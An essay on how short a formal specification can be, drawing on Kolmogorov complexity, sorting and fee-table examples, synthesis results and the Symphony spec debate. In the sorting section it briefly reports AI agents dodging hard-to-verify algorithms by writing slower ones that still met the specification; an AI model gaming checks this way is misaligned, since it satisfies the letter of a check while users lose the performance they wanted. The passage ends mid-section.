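# How Short Can a Specification Be? The Complexity of Required Behavior as a Lower Limit on Specification Size

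## Specifications, programs and what it means for one to be shorter

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program does what its makers want. The program is a list of instructions for a computer, and the specification is a precise statement of what the program must do. The proof shows that the program meets the specification, in steps fine enough for a small piece of software, called a proof checker, to confirm each one. A test tries the program on a few inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. Engineers have verified serious software this way. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, list a C compiler, a file system and their own seL4, an operating-system kernel (the innermost layer of an operating system, which controls access to the hardware).

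Once the checker has accepted the proof, nobody has to read the proof or the program to know that the program meets its specification. These proofs can be long. The longest of the 1,054 accepted proofs in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) is 1,167 lines, for a program of 55 lines.

The checker compares the program with the specification, but it has nothing to compare the specification with. People have to judge whether the specification is right, because that depends on what they want. Klein and colleagues note that their proof about seL4 does not by itself show that the specified behavior is the behavior anyone intended. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which covers a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote together with machine-checked proofs, describes a defect in an encoder for FrodoKEM, a scheme for exchanging encryption keys.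 The encoder's specification did not match the published standard, and the checker accepted a correct proof that the encoder met that specification.

There is also a measurement of how much rides on this. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), AI agents had to fix real issues in existing software, and unaided they resolved 85.0% of them. With a correct specification in hand they resolved 94.0% to 96.2%, depending on the verification tool. Agents that first wrote their own specifications gained nothing. (Some of the improvement came from the specification revealing which functions to change. Compared with agents that had only that hint, it was still worth 6.9 points on average.)

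People have to judge the specification, so formal verification is worthwhile only if that is easier than judging the program. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) calls this the premise of formal verification and questions how useful a proof is when the specification is longer or harder to read than the program. It is far from obvious that the premise holds for file systems, network protocols or tax software, because their required behavior may be so detailed that any full statement of it is about as long as a readable program.

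### A specification as a set of acceptable programs

Every program either meets a given specification or fails it, so a specification corresponds to the set of programs that meet it. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge define a specification as such a set. Given two conditions P and Q, it contains every program that, started in a state where P holds, finishes in a state where Q holds. If P is "X is greater than zero" and Q is "Y is the square of X", the set contains a program that multiplies X by itself and one that adds up the first X odd numbers. It also contains a program that sets both X and Y to 1, which is almost certainly not what the person who wrote the condition intended.

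The same idea works for larger software. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write programs and proofs together, expresses each specification as a function that takes an implementation and returns a true-or-false statement about it. One specification, for a small bank ledger, requires that a new account have a balance of zero.

Surfing Complexity's *Formal specs as sets of behaviors* (2025) treats a specification as a set of behaviors (possible runs) rather than a set of programs. The two views are compatible, since a program is acceptable when all its behaviors are in the allowed set. A set of programs can also capture requirements on the program itself, such as its speed, that are hard to express as a set of permitted runs, and Coglio (2025) makes use of this.

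A stricter specification allows fewer programs. A program or a stricter specification refines a specification if it has only behaviors that the original allows. Meyer and Weber (2025) treat programs and specifications as the same kind of object and define both correctness and refinement by the ordinary subset relation. Coglio uses refinement as a working method, starting from a condition that covers all possible implementations and tightening it until exactly one program remains.

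Refinement can fail in ways that are easy to miss. Wayne's *Specification Refinement* begins with a counter shared by several threads (parts of one program that run at the same time), where each thread adds one in a single step. A more detailed design in which each thread reads the counter and later writes back the new value does not refine the simple one, because two threads can read the same number and one of their additions is then lost.

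A complete specification settles every aspect of behavior that the program's users care about, while a partial one settles only one or a few properties. *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that a specification should be complete enough that nobody has to read the code to find out what it does or how to use it. This can be hard even for a function that returns the largest number in a set, the example in Computer Things' *What is a "Specification"?* (2021). A test that the largest of 1, 3 and 2 is 3 also accepts a program that returns the largest absolute value. The general statement that the result is in the set and no member exceeds it excludes that program but still leaves open what happens when the set is empty.

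Partial specifications are attractive because they stay short while the program grows. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of AI-written online-banking software, reports that one conservation invariant (a rule such as "no operation creates or destroys money") and its proof carried over unchanged from a one-time variant to a scheduled one, although the code grew substantially. The rule could stay the same because it constrains very little of the program's behavior, so even a bank that refused every payment would satisfy it.

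### Sorting, and a delivery fee

Sorting is the standard example of a short specification for a long program. A sorting program takes a list of integers A and returns a list R with the same integers in increasing order. "In increasing order" is the part everyone remembers, and on its own it is not enough. The blog Microkerneldude, in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), adds one condition at a time and looks at what still slips through. Require only that R is ordered and as long as A, and a program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on is acceptable. (A slide from the University of Washington has the same error as a "classic mis-specification".) Require also that every element of R occur in A, and a program may still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. What finally excludes the impostors is that each integer must occur equally often in both lists. That condition makes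 the ones about length and membership redundant, so two lines remain:

```
R[i-1] <= R[i]               for every position i after the first
count(v, R) = count(v, A)    for every integer v
```

Here count(v, L) is the number of times v occurs in the list L. For any A, exactly one list R passes, so the two lines determine the output for infinitely many inputs.

Programs that sort quickly are much longer than the two-line specification. The class that sorts arrays of numbers in Java's standard library has more than 3,000 lines and uses four different algorithms, according to the KeY project's *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* (2017). Mistakes are easier to miss in a program that long than in two lines. When de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove TimSort, another widely used sorting routine, correct, they found that it could crash on certain inputs because it checked only the three most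 recent sorted stretches of the list when it had to check four. People had been running that code for years.

If the program sorts records by a key, users may want records with equal keys to keep their old order, which takes another condition. The two lines also don't limit running time, so they allow a very slow program. This happens in practice, as Ye and colleagues found when agents avoided hard-to-verify algorithms by writing simpler ones that met the same specifications. A limit on the number of steps would add perhaps one line.

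Suppose an online shop charges €4.90 for delivery, with a dozen exceptions. The first rule that applies to an order o decides the fee.

| Specification | Program |
|---|---|
| Customer collects the order: free | `if o.collect: return 0` |
| Replacement for a faulty item: free | `if o.replacement: return 0` |
| Gift cards only: free | `if o.gift_cards_only: return 0` |
| Any item over 30 kg: 39.00 | `if o.heaviest > 30: return 39.00` |
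| Chilled goods: 12.50 | `if o.chilled: return 12.50` |
| Island address: 14.00 | `if o.zone == "island": return 14.00` |
| Mountain address, December to March: 9.00 | `if o.zone == "mountain" and o.month in (12,1,2,3): return 9.00` |
| Same-day delivery: 11.00 | `if o.same_day: return 11.00` |
| Member, order of 25.00 or more: free | `if o.member and o.total >= 25: return 0` |
| Any order of 60.00 or more: free | `if o.total >= 60: return 0` |
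| Student: 2.50 | `if o.student: return 2.50` |
| Fits the letterbox: 1.90 | `if o.letterbox: return 1.90` |
| All other orders: 4.90 | `return 4.90` |

The two columns are nearly the same text. Deleting any row on the left changes what some customer pays. The order of the rows matters too. Swapping the lines for chilled goods and islands raises the fee for a chilled order to an island from 12.50 to 14.00. It is easy to prove that the right column meets the left one, and the proof would catch a typing error. But reading the left column carefully takes a reviewer as much work as reading the right one. A partial specification can be much shorter, such as "the fee is never below 0 or above 39", but a program that charges everybody €39 would meet it.

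Real systems, such as file systems and tax codes, fall somewhere between these two cases. How much work people save by reviewing specifications instead of programs depends on how much of the system resembles the fee table.

### Four lengths

Sorting seems to beat the delivery fee by a factor of 1,500. Most of that factor has little to do with specifications. Discussions of the subject tend to mix up four lengths: the specification, the shortest possible program with the required behavior, a clean implementation (readable, with no code added for speed or for one particular platform), and the production code that people actually run. A clean implementation of sorting is short too:

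```
sort([])            = []
sort(x : rest)      = insert(x, sort(rest))
insert(x, [])       = [x]
insert(x, y : rest) = if x <= y then x : y : rest else y : insert(x, rest)
```

(The notation x : rest means a list that starts with x.) The specification takes two lines and the program takes four. The specification still has an advantage because it states the goal directly, while one has to think through the recursion to be sure that the program sorts. But that advantage is modest, far less than 1,500 to one.

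Comparing a specification with production code mainly shows how much engineers have added for speed and for particular machines, but it reveals little about how complicated the required behavior is. For review, the relevant comparison is with a clean implementation. If the two are about equally long, a reviewer could as well read the clean program and have a machine prove the fast one equivalent to it. The length of the shortest possible program, known as the Kolmogorov complexity, is a lower limit on the length of a specification in any notation, though the program itself would usually be too unreadable for anyone to want to review. The gap between clean and production code shows how much code is added for performance, which is a lot for sorting and almost nothing for the delivery fee.

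The limited data on how specification length grows with code length are mixed. *VeriLadder* (2026) examines small hardware designs, each with a description in plain sentences. A description was accepted only if a circuit built from it was provably equivalent to the original. Among the 842 designs of 31 to 100 lines, the median was 40 lines of code and 15 sentences. Above 100 lines, where there were only 16 designs, it was 110 lines and 20 sentences. Description length grew roughly as the 0.22nd power of code length, so doubling the code lengthened the description by about a sixth. For the seL4 kernel, however, Klein and colleagues compared the specification and C code of each call that the kernel offers to programs, and found that the two grow in proportion. Their abstract specification aims to cover all behavior that users can see, including errors, and they concede that large code will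 then have large specifications. Their remedy is to prove general properties of the specification, such as that no data change without authorization, because these have much shorter statements.

The disagreement may come partly from the subject matter and partly from the units. Sentences and lines of logic are different measures of length, and someone turning a plain-language description into a circuit can use convention to fill in what the description leaves out.

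### Measuring size

Length is usually measured in lines, excluding comments and blank lines, and the count depends heavily on the language. *Comparative Study of Eight Formal Specifications of the Message Authenticator Algorithm* (Garavel and Marsso, 2018) compares eight specifications of one small cryptographic function from banking. The version in the specification language VDM has 275 lines and the one in Z has 608. A version in a bare notation of rewrite rules has 1,575, partly because its writers had to define numbers and arithmetic from scratch and partly because it includes 203 test cases. The function's designers had implemented it in 182 lines of C. That count also reflects choices by Garavel and Marsso, who left out printing statements and several non-essential functions and split up lines that held more than one instruction. Length also varies by language for hardware descriptions.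 In *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019), one partial specification of the x86 processor takes about 1,600 lines in the language Sail, 1,095 in MM0 and 766 in Lean.

Lines of logic are also denser than lines of C, and each takes longer to read. A line of logic can express a claim about every integer at once, and it often relies on library definitions, such as `count` in the sorting example, that are left out of the specification's length. A line of C typically performs one small operation.

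Counting tokens, the separate names, numbers and symbols in a text, removes the effect of layout. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) cites a verification effort with about 2,500 tokens of C and 7,700 tokens of annotations. Such annotations usually contain hints for the prover as well as the specification, so the annotation count overstates how much a reviewer would have to judge. Compressing the specification and the program and comparing their sizes in bytes reduces the effect of repetition. Java's sorting class, for example, would shrink considerably because it repeats its routines for different types of number. But compressed size is a poor guide to how long a person needs to read the original.

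Specification sizes can't be usefully compared in any unit if the specifications differ in completeness. Leaving a condition out of the sorting specification, for example, makes it shorter while the program stays the same. Among the verified systems Microkerneldude lists, seL4 has 4,900 lines of specification and 8,500 of code, and CertiKOS, another kernel, has 1,400 and 6,500. CertiKOS's lower ratio of specification to code is meaningful only if one knows what each specification leaves open.

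A short specification is also not necessarily easy to write. In the blueprint essay, the creator of TLA+ describes specifying a tool that lays out formulas neatly on the page. The specification consisted of six alignment rules, which took 850 lines of code to implement. The rules were easy to implement but hard to get right, because it is difficult to foresee how rules will interact. Debugging them was still much easier than debugging 850 lines of code.

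These distinctions bear on a proposal that has become more attractive as AI systems have learned to write code. Machines would write the program and the proof, a small checker would confirm the proof, and people would review only the specification. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, contrasts auditing 5,000 lines of generated code with reading a 25-line specification, and estimates that reviewers would save more than 90% of their attention. The first planned measurement behind that estimate compares lines of specification with lines of implementation and proof together. But nobody reads the proof under either arrangement, and generated code may be long only because it has to be fast. The ratio would look excellent for sorting, and it could look respectable even for the delivery fee, where reading the specification instead of the code saves the reviewer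 nothing.

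## What information theory proves about the shortest possible specification

A cleverer notation probably couldn't shrink the thirteen delivery-fee rules to three lines, but it is hard to be sure by checking notations one at a time, because people can always invent another. Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s, lets us reason about all notations at once.

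### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the data and stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which a program can print using only a loop and the number 10,000. The first million digits of π look random but are nearly as simple, because a short program computes them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.

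Most software computes a function instead of printing one fixed text. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) defines the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that returns the right value for every input. This can be far less than the complexity of the text of a particular program that computes the function, because that text may include code that never runs.

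These lengths depend on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose the shortest Java program for some task is 5,000 bits long. Putting a Java interpreter written in Lisp in front of it makes a Lisp program for the same task. The shortest Lisp program is therefore at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every task. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares this construction to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that includes its own unpacking program. The same argument applies to specification languages that a computer can evaluate.

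The constant can be as large as an interpreter, which may take thousands of lines. That is minor for a system with a hundred thousand lines of requirements, but it makes the result almost useless for a specification of fifty lines. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that the theory is about growth and that a complexity figure for a single object means little. For small programs, the choice of notation may matter more than anything else, as Garavel and Marsso's comparison suggests.

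Conditional Kolmogorov complexity accounts for the fact that readers of a specification already know a lot. The complexity of x given y is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is last year's price list and x is this year's, the program only has to contain the changes. For a specification, y could be a library of definitions or the conventions of a trade, such as how accountants round.

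*Decidable By Construction* (2026) applies the conditional form to a shared library of laws with accepted proofs. A program that relies on one of the laws records the law, its parameters, and evidence that its conditions hold, and this short record is enough to reconstruct the full evidence. According to the paper, a fair comparison of two libraries has to include their own lengths, because shared knowledge can't shorten a description by much more than its own length. If a specification takes 900 lines with the help of a 1,000-line library, then about 1,900 lines are enough without it. A library reduces the total length when many specifications use it.

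### Counting descriptions

There are 2^n strings of exactly n bits, but only 2^n − 1 shorter strings that could serve as their descriptions. Each description describes at most one string, so at least one n-bit string has no shorter description, and very few have a much shorter one.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 tariff codes with a 16-bit rate for each, a whole number from 0 to 65,535. Suppose also that the rates are independent, so that every combination is equally likely and knowing some of them is no help in guessing the rest. The table then holds 160,000 bits, or 20,000 bytes. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that fewer than one in 2^k strings of a given length have a description more than k bits shorter than themselves. For the rate table this gives:

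| Description shorter than 20,000 bytes by more than | Share of all possible tables that have one |
|---|---|
| 1 byte | less than 1 in 256 |
| 10 bytes | less than 1 in 10^24 |
| 100 bytes | less than 1 in 10^240 |
| 1,000 bytes | less than 1 in 10^2,408 |

The meaning of the descriptions plays no part in the argument. It covers Python, temporal logic, legal English and notations that nobody has invented yet, as long as the notation is fixed before the rates are and each text picks out at most one table. (Someone could invent a notation afterwards in which a single letter stands for this table, but then readers would need the table to understand the letter.)

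A program that applies the rates needs the same 20,000 bytes plus a line to look up a code. With one rate per line, the specification has 10,000 lines and the program has a few more, so the reviewer is no better off than with the delivery fee.

The result in this example depends on the entries being independent, and real tables are more regular. If only twenty different rates occur, in no particular order, each entry takes about 4.3 bits, and the table shrinks to roughly 5,400 bytes. If the rates follow a formula, the specification can give the formula instead of the table.

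### A specification is already a slow program

Counting applies to tables in general, and one learns nothing from it about a given system. For that one needs a link between a specification and the programs that meet it. Suppose a computer can check whether output y is allowed for input x, with a function `allowed(x, y)` that always stops and answers yes or no. Suppose also that every input has at least one allowed output. Then this program meets the specification:

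```
def implement(x):
    for y in all_strings():      # "", 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, ...
        if allowed(x, y):
            return y
```

The list of all strings, ordered by length, contains every possible output, so the loop reaches an allowed one after finitely many tries. Whatever the program returns has passed the check. Apart from the text of `allowed`, which is the specification, the program consists of a few lines that never change. Therefore

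```
length of the simplest allowed implementation  <=  length of the specification + c
```

where the simplest implementation is the shortest one and c is a constant. If the specification is in the same language as the program, c is a handful of lines. Otherwise it includes an evaluator for the specification language.

This means a checkable specification cannot be shorter than the simplest implementation it allows, minus c. If every acceptable program is at least 20,000 bytes long, a 2,000-byte specification must leave something out, unless the evaluator accounts for the difference.

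If the specification allows several outputs for some inputs, the bound depends on the simplest program it allows. A specification that accepted any rates could be met by one line of code that always returns 0, so the bound would be almost zero. *Coding-Logic Correspondence* (2025) describes a similar notion from the literature on Kolmogorov complexity, where a problem is a set of strings and a solution is an algorithm that generates any one of them.

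If the specification allows exactly one output per input, the bound also holds in the opposite direction. Any program p can serve as a specification, since a computer can check whether y equals p(x). The shortest checkable specification and the shortest program therefore differ in length by at most a constant.

### Systems that respond step by step

File systems and network protocols handle a sequence of requests instead of a single input, and respond to each request before receiving the next. Trying responses until one passes the check is not enough for such programs, because a response that passes now can leave the program with no allowed response later. For example, a hotel with ten rooms might have a rule that every guest with a confirmed booking gets a room. Its booking program may confirm or decline any request. Confirming an eleventh booking for the same night breaks no rule at the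 time, but if all eleven guests arrive, the program has no allowed response left.

The search therefore has to run over strategies, which fix a response to every possible history of requests. Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012), in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*, construct a program that does this one step at a time. Before each output, it tests each candidate to see whether the remaining requirements can still be met from the resulting state, whatever inputs follow. If the requirements could be met at the start, they can still be met after every step, so the program always finds a suitable output.

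Sometimes no strategy can satisfy a specification, even though it isn't contradictory. *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) gives the example of a system that must send one signal exactly when another signal is going to arrive. Runs that satisfy this are easy to write down afterwards, but a program would have to know in advance whether the other signal will arrive.

With finitely many states, the test for dead ends is a finite calculation, so the bound holds as before, with the general algorithm for the test included in the constant. With unlimited memory, the bound can fail completely. Suppose all programs are numbered, and a system must output one bit per step such that its nth bit differs from whatever bit program n prints for input n, if it ever prints one. A checker eventually catches every violation by running those programs for as many steps as the session has lasted. Acceptable sequences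 of bits exist, but no program can produce one, because that program would have a number, say 812, and its 812th bit would have to differ from itself.

### Running time

The search program is too slow to use. Even if it tried only rearrangements of its input, sorting 20 different numbers could take 2.4 × 10^18 attempts, or 77 years at a billion per second. The lower limit doesn't depend on speed, so a specification can be far shorter than any program fast enough to use. For example, "Find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is N" fits on one line, but the fastest known methods for finding them require long programs and still fail on many thousand-digit numbers.

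In theory, a program need not be longer to be fast. Hutter describes a program that is about as short as the shortest program provably equivalent to it and, on large enough inputs, takes at most about five times as long as any equivalent program whose speed one can prove. It spends a tenth of its time searching for proofs that some other program computes the same function within a certain time, another tenth computing those time bounds, and the rest running the best candidate found so far.

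The search's startup time, however, grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and a proof of only 1,000 bits already means more than 10^300 steps. Hutter calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous", so for inputs of practical size, somebody has to write out the fast algorithm.

The extra text needed for fast algorithms is one reason short specifications can be hard to implement. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests how often language models can write a program that provably meets a given specification. Specification length was the weakest of three predictors of success, and longer solutions were more likely to be wrong. The paper's explanation is that simple problems can have long solutions.

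### Specifications that no computer can check

The search program also needs a check that always stops, which a specification containing the words "for every" may not allow. The sorting specification requires every integer to occur equally often in both lists. There are infinitely many integers, but a checker only has to look at those in the lists, since all others occur zero times in both. Some other specifications can't be reduced to a finite check in this way.

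Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, studies B(n), the largest number that any program of at most n bits prints before it stops. There are only finitely many programs that short, so one of them prints the largest number, and B(n) is well defined. Now consider this specification of a table:

```
for every n from 1 to 160,000:   row n = B(n)
```

The specification may take a few pages, including a definition of the programming language. However, any program that prints the table must be at least about 160,000 bits long. If a program P prints the table, an extra instruction can make it print only the number in the last row plus 1, which is B(160,000) + 1. No program of 160,000 bits or fewer can print a number that large, so the modified program must be longer than 160,000 bits, and P is at most slightly shorter. The minimum is therefore about 20,000 bytes, the same as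 for the insurer's rates, but here a short text determines the whole table.

The search program fails because no general method can check a proposed value of B(n). Checking one would require knowing that none of the short programs still running will ever stop and print something larger. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) explains why a variant that counts steps has the same problem. If we knew the longest time that programs of a given size can run before stopping, we could decide whether a particular program of that size ever stops by running it for that long. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

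The longest finite runs of Turing machines, the theory's simple model computers, also grow very quickly as internal states are added. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) gives them as 6, 21 and 107 steps for two, three and four states. For five states, the longest run is 47,176,870 steps. That value was still unproved in 2009, but researchers have since proved it in Rocq, a program for checking proofs, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

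The example also works without enormous entries. Another such table is the alphabetically first table of 10,000 16-bit rates that no program shorter than 19,000 bytes prints. The counting argument guarantees that this table exists, and the previous sentence describes it.

Exceptions like these matter less for verified software, because the search can look for proofs instead of running a check. A program can go through all pairs of a program and a proof, shortest first, until it finds a correct proof that the paired program meets the specification, and then run that program. The text of the searching program is again the specification plus a constant, which now includes a proof checker. The search succeeds if at least one program can be proved to meet the specification from a fixed set of sound axioms, and the simplest allowed implementation is then at most a constant longer than the specification.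 This holds even if the specification quantifies over infinitely many cases, and it holds for systems that respond step by step. For the busy-beaver table, no such proof exists unless the axioms themselves take up most of the 160,000 bits.

### No proof of a high floor for a particular system

Chaitin showed that for any formal theory that proves no falsehoods, there is a limit L such that the theory never proves a statement of the form "the complexity of x is greater than n" with n above L. It would be useful to prove that a particular system, such as a national tax code, has no specification below 50,000 lines, but the theory cannot prove such a bound if it is above L.

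Shen gives a short proof. If a theory proved such statements for arbitrarily large n, a program could generate its theorems one by one, stop at the first that puts the complexity of some x above a billion bits, and print that x. The program contains only the theory's rules and the number one billion, so it is far shorter than a billion bits. But no program of a billion bits or fewer can print x, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to functions if the program runs what it finds instead of printing it, and the search bound extends the reasoning to specifications.

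The insurer's table has 160,000 bits, or 20,000 bytes, and nearly all tables of that size need a specification of almost 20,000 bytes. But by Shen's rough estimate, no proof in arithmetic or set theory can show that a particular table needs more than about 100,000 bits, or 12,500 bytes.

The real limit is probably much lower. BusyBeaverWiki lists ever smaller Turing machines whose behavior set theory cannot settle. The smallest had 7,910 states in 2016 and 215 by October 2026. The upper bound comes from a machine that goes through all possible proofs in set theory and halts if it finds a contradiction, which is similar to what the program in Chaitin's argument must do. Writing down a 215-state machine takes about 4,200 bits.

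Claims that a particular task is irreducibly complicated must rest on something other than proof. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) reports a conjecture that many tasks have no formal description shorter than a million lines of code, and lists email drafting and translation among the tasks that are very hard to specify. Its examples of long specifications include the EU's AI Act, which is 144 pages long and far from formal, and the documents that define web standards. These documents give only an upper limit on the length of the shortest specification, because somebody may still find a shorter one.

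Compression, too, can show that the floor on specification size is low but not that it is high. Grünwald and Vitányi suggest estimating complexity with an ordinary compression program such as gzip. If gzip shrinks a clean implementation to a tenth of its length, the floor is clearly low. If gzip hardly shrinks it, the floor may be high, or the implementation may be like the digits of π, which gzip cannot reduce to the few lines of code that generate them.

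The origin of a table is better evidence of whether it has a short specification. If hundreds of committees set its rates over decades for unrelated reasons, the counting argument makes a short specification overwhelmingly improbable, even though nobody can prove that none exists.

### Specifications much shorter than their state machines

Reactive synthesis automatically derives programs from specifications of systems that respond to a stream of inputs. The specifications are usually formulas of temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For example, linear temporal logic (LTL) can express "always, if a request arrives, a grant eventually follows". Fearnley and colleagues cite Pnueli and Rosner's classical result that synthesis from LTL can take doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2^n) steps for a formula of length n. Pnueli attributes one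 exponential to translating the formula into a state machine that may guess, and the other to removing the guesses.

That result concerns the time it takes to find a program. *Synthesis of Trigger Properties* credits later work by Rosner with a result about program size. Some temporal specifications can be met only by programs at least doubly exponentially larger than the specification.

Fearnley and colleagues point out that the arguments against much shorter specifications measure a system's size by its number of states, and that a program can be exponentially smaller than its list of states. For example, an n-bit counter has 2^n states but takes only a few lines of code.

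Even a doubly exponential gap can be harmless for this reason. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) corrected and implemented a family of LTL formulas for inputs made up of n-letter words, each letter a or b, followed by a marker and one last word. The formula is true if the last word equals one of the earlier ones, and the formula's length grows only slightly faster than n. A state machine that reads the input once needs a separate state for every set of words it may have seen. A program can instead keep one bit for each possible word and set it to 1 when the word occurs.

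| Letters per word | Possible words | States needed for the sets | Memory for the set in a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 1 byte |
| 5 | 32 | about 4 billion | 4 bytes |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 | 128 bytes |

Fearnley and colleagues call a program small if its text and its memory are both at most polynomial in the length of the formula it must satisfy. For CTL, a temporal logic about branching futures, they prove that every formula that some system can satisfy has a small program if and only if PSPACE = EXPTIME, that is, if every problem solvable in exponential time is also solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

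If small programs always existed, an algorithm could guess one and check it against the formula using little memory. This would solve a problem as hard as any in EXPTIME, so PSPACE would equal EXPTIME. Conversely, if PSPACE = EXPTIME, the test for dead ends needs little memory, so a program that runs it before every output is small.

Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, in which case some formulas have no small program. Proving that a specific family of formulas has no small programs would settle a famous open question. Fearnley and colleagues infer from this that the formulas people write in practice may well have small programs. The inference is not very strong, since a formula can lack a small program without anyone being able to prove it.

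For programs that must also respond in polynomial time, the matching condition is that EXPTIME lies in P/poly. P/poly is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with the help of a precomputed text of polynomial length that depends only on the size of the input. Most researchers doubt this condition as well. For LTL there are only partial results, with exponential sizes instead of polynomial ones.

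If memory and time are unlimited, the length of a program is never the obstacle, because a general synthesis algorithm plus the formula is always a correct program, as in the search bound. These results leave open how much additional memory or precomputed text a usable program needs. They provide no way for a checkable specification to be shorter than the simplest program it allows.

### When the floor reaches the clean implementation

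A clean implementation is longer than the simplest allowed program mainly because it has to finish in reasonable time. Readable names and layout also add some length, but a good specification needs them too. The lower limit on specification size therefore reaches the length of a clean implementation when the program is mostly case analysis, each case contains facts that don't follow from the others, and computing the answer needs no clever algorithm. The insurer's table meets these conditions, but sorting does not, because a fast program has to spell out a method that the specification leaves out.

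Most programs mix the two. Suppose a route planner has 300 lines of search code and a table of 10,000 road tolls, one per line. Its specification can replace the search code with about five lines, which require that the route connect the two places and that no other route be cheaper. The tolls have to stay, so the reviewer reads 10,005 lines instead of 10,300. With only 100 tolls, the reviewer would read 105 lines instead of 400.

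## Whether a complete specification is just a program in another language

Programmers have long had a rough version of this lower limit that doesn't rely on information theory. A popular comic strip ends with the claim that a specification comprehensive and precise enough to generate a program is simply code. Whether this is true now matters in practice, because AI agents turn English documents into working programs. If the claim is right, people who review the document instead of the program are still reading the program, in another language.

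The argument that a complete specification is just a program in another language has two premises. The first is that a specification reliably yields the right program only if it settles every decision that goes into the program. The second is that anyone can mechanically translate such a specification into a programming language. Together they imply that a sufficiently detailed specification is already code, and that writing it takes as much work as programming.

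The search program from the previous section can run any checkable specification, which supports a weak form of the translation premise. But it is so slow that most people would not call the two-line specification of sorting "code" just because the search program can run it. The argument is more convincing for something like the delivery fee, where the mechanical translation is also the program one would want to run.

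### The Symphony specification

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gabriella Gonzalez defends the comic strip's claim. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that watches a team's issue tracker and keeps a coding agent working on every open task. OpenAI released it mainly as a written specification and suggests that readers ask their own agents to build it in any language they like. The specification is 2,169 lines long, according to Lossless Group's profile of the project, *Symphony*.

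Parts of the specification are almost code. The waiting time before a retry is a formula, `min(10000 * 2^(attempt - 1), agent.max_retry_backoff_ms)`, which gives 10 seconds after the first failure and doubles after each further one, up to a default limit of five minutes. A programmer could paste it into most languages with small changes. One section lists the 14 pieces of data that the program keeps about each running agent session, and another gives the start-up routine in pseudocode. Gonzalez concludes that a document precise enough to generate a working program reliably must be code or something very like it.

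Gonzalez also tried the method by asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in Haskell from the specification. The resulting program had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on the sample task of creating an empty repository. The specification is already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own Elixir implementation, and she compares making it even longer to Borges's story about a map the size of the empire it shows.

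The failed build is weaker evidence than it looks that the specification was too short. A bug can occur because the specification left something open and the agent guessed badly, or because the agent ignored what the specification said. Only bugs of the first kind, where the faulty program violates no sentence in the specification, would support the claim that it was too short. Gonzalez does not sort the bugs this way.

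OpenAI reported more success than Gonzalez. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, report that OpenAI's agent Codex built the Elixir version in one attempt. They then had Codex implement the specification in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and used the results to find ambiguities and simplify the system. They say that it succeeded every time, but don't explain how they judged success. They did not list Haskell, and their post appeared six weeks after Gonzalez's, so the specification may have improved in between. The evidence is therefore one failure that a critic described in detail and several successes that the makers reported without detail, using different agents and perhaps different versions of the specification.

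Gonzalez also cites YAML, a widely used format for configuration files. It has an extremely detailed specification and a conformance suite (a shared collection of tests), yet most implementations do not fully conform. She offers this as further evidence that generating code from specifications is unreliable. But it also counts against the translation premise, because if a text that detailed still leads careful people to different programs, turning detailed prose into code is not a mechanical step.

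Symphony's specification resembles code partly because of how OpenAI wrote it. The engineer who built Symphony explains in *Building Symphony* that he started from the reference implementation, extracted its concepts into text, and fixed gaps after Codex had tried to implement the text in several languages. (Kotliarskyi and colleagues say the specification came before the Elixir version.) A description of an existing program easily keeps that program's structure. For example, three of the 14 pieces of session data are token counts from the latest report, which help the program avoid counting the same usage twice. Users only need the totals to be right, and a specification of behavior could require that in one line without fixing how the program tracks usage.

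The specification also leaves open some matters that are important to users. Each implementer decides when an agent may run commands without asking a person and how strictly a sandbox confines it. Because the document is longer than a behavioral specification in some places and incomplete in others, its ratio of one to six is weak evidence of how short a complete specification of Symphony could be. The engineer calls the document "not perfect" and describes it as a point on a spectrum between a bare idea and a finished implementation. He sees the remaining freedom as an advantage because other programmers can adapt the system to their own tools.

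Gonzalez also argues that people used to write specifications to think before coding, and that companies adopting them for speed will skip the thinking. That may well be true, but it concerns the quality of specifications rather than their minimum length.

### A specification only has to satisfy the person who wants the program

In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Hillel Wayne starts from the same comic strip and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that a specification is different from code because it usually allows many programs, while code is a single program.

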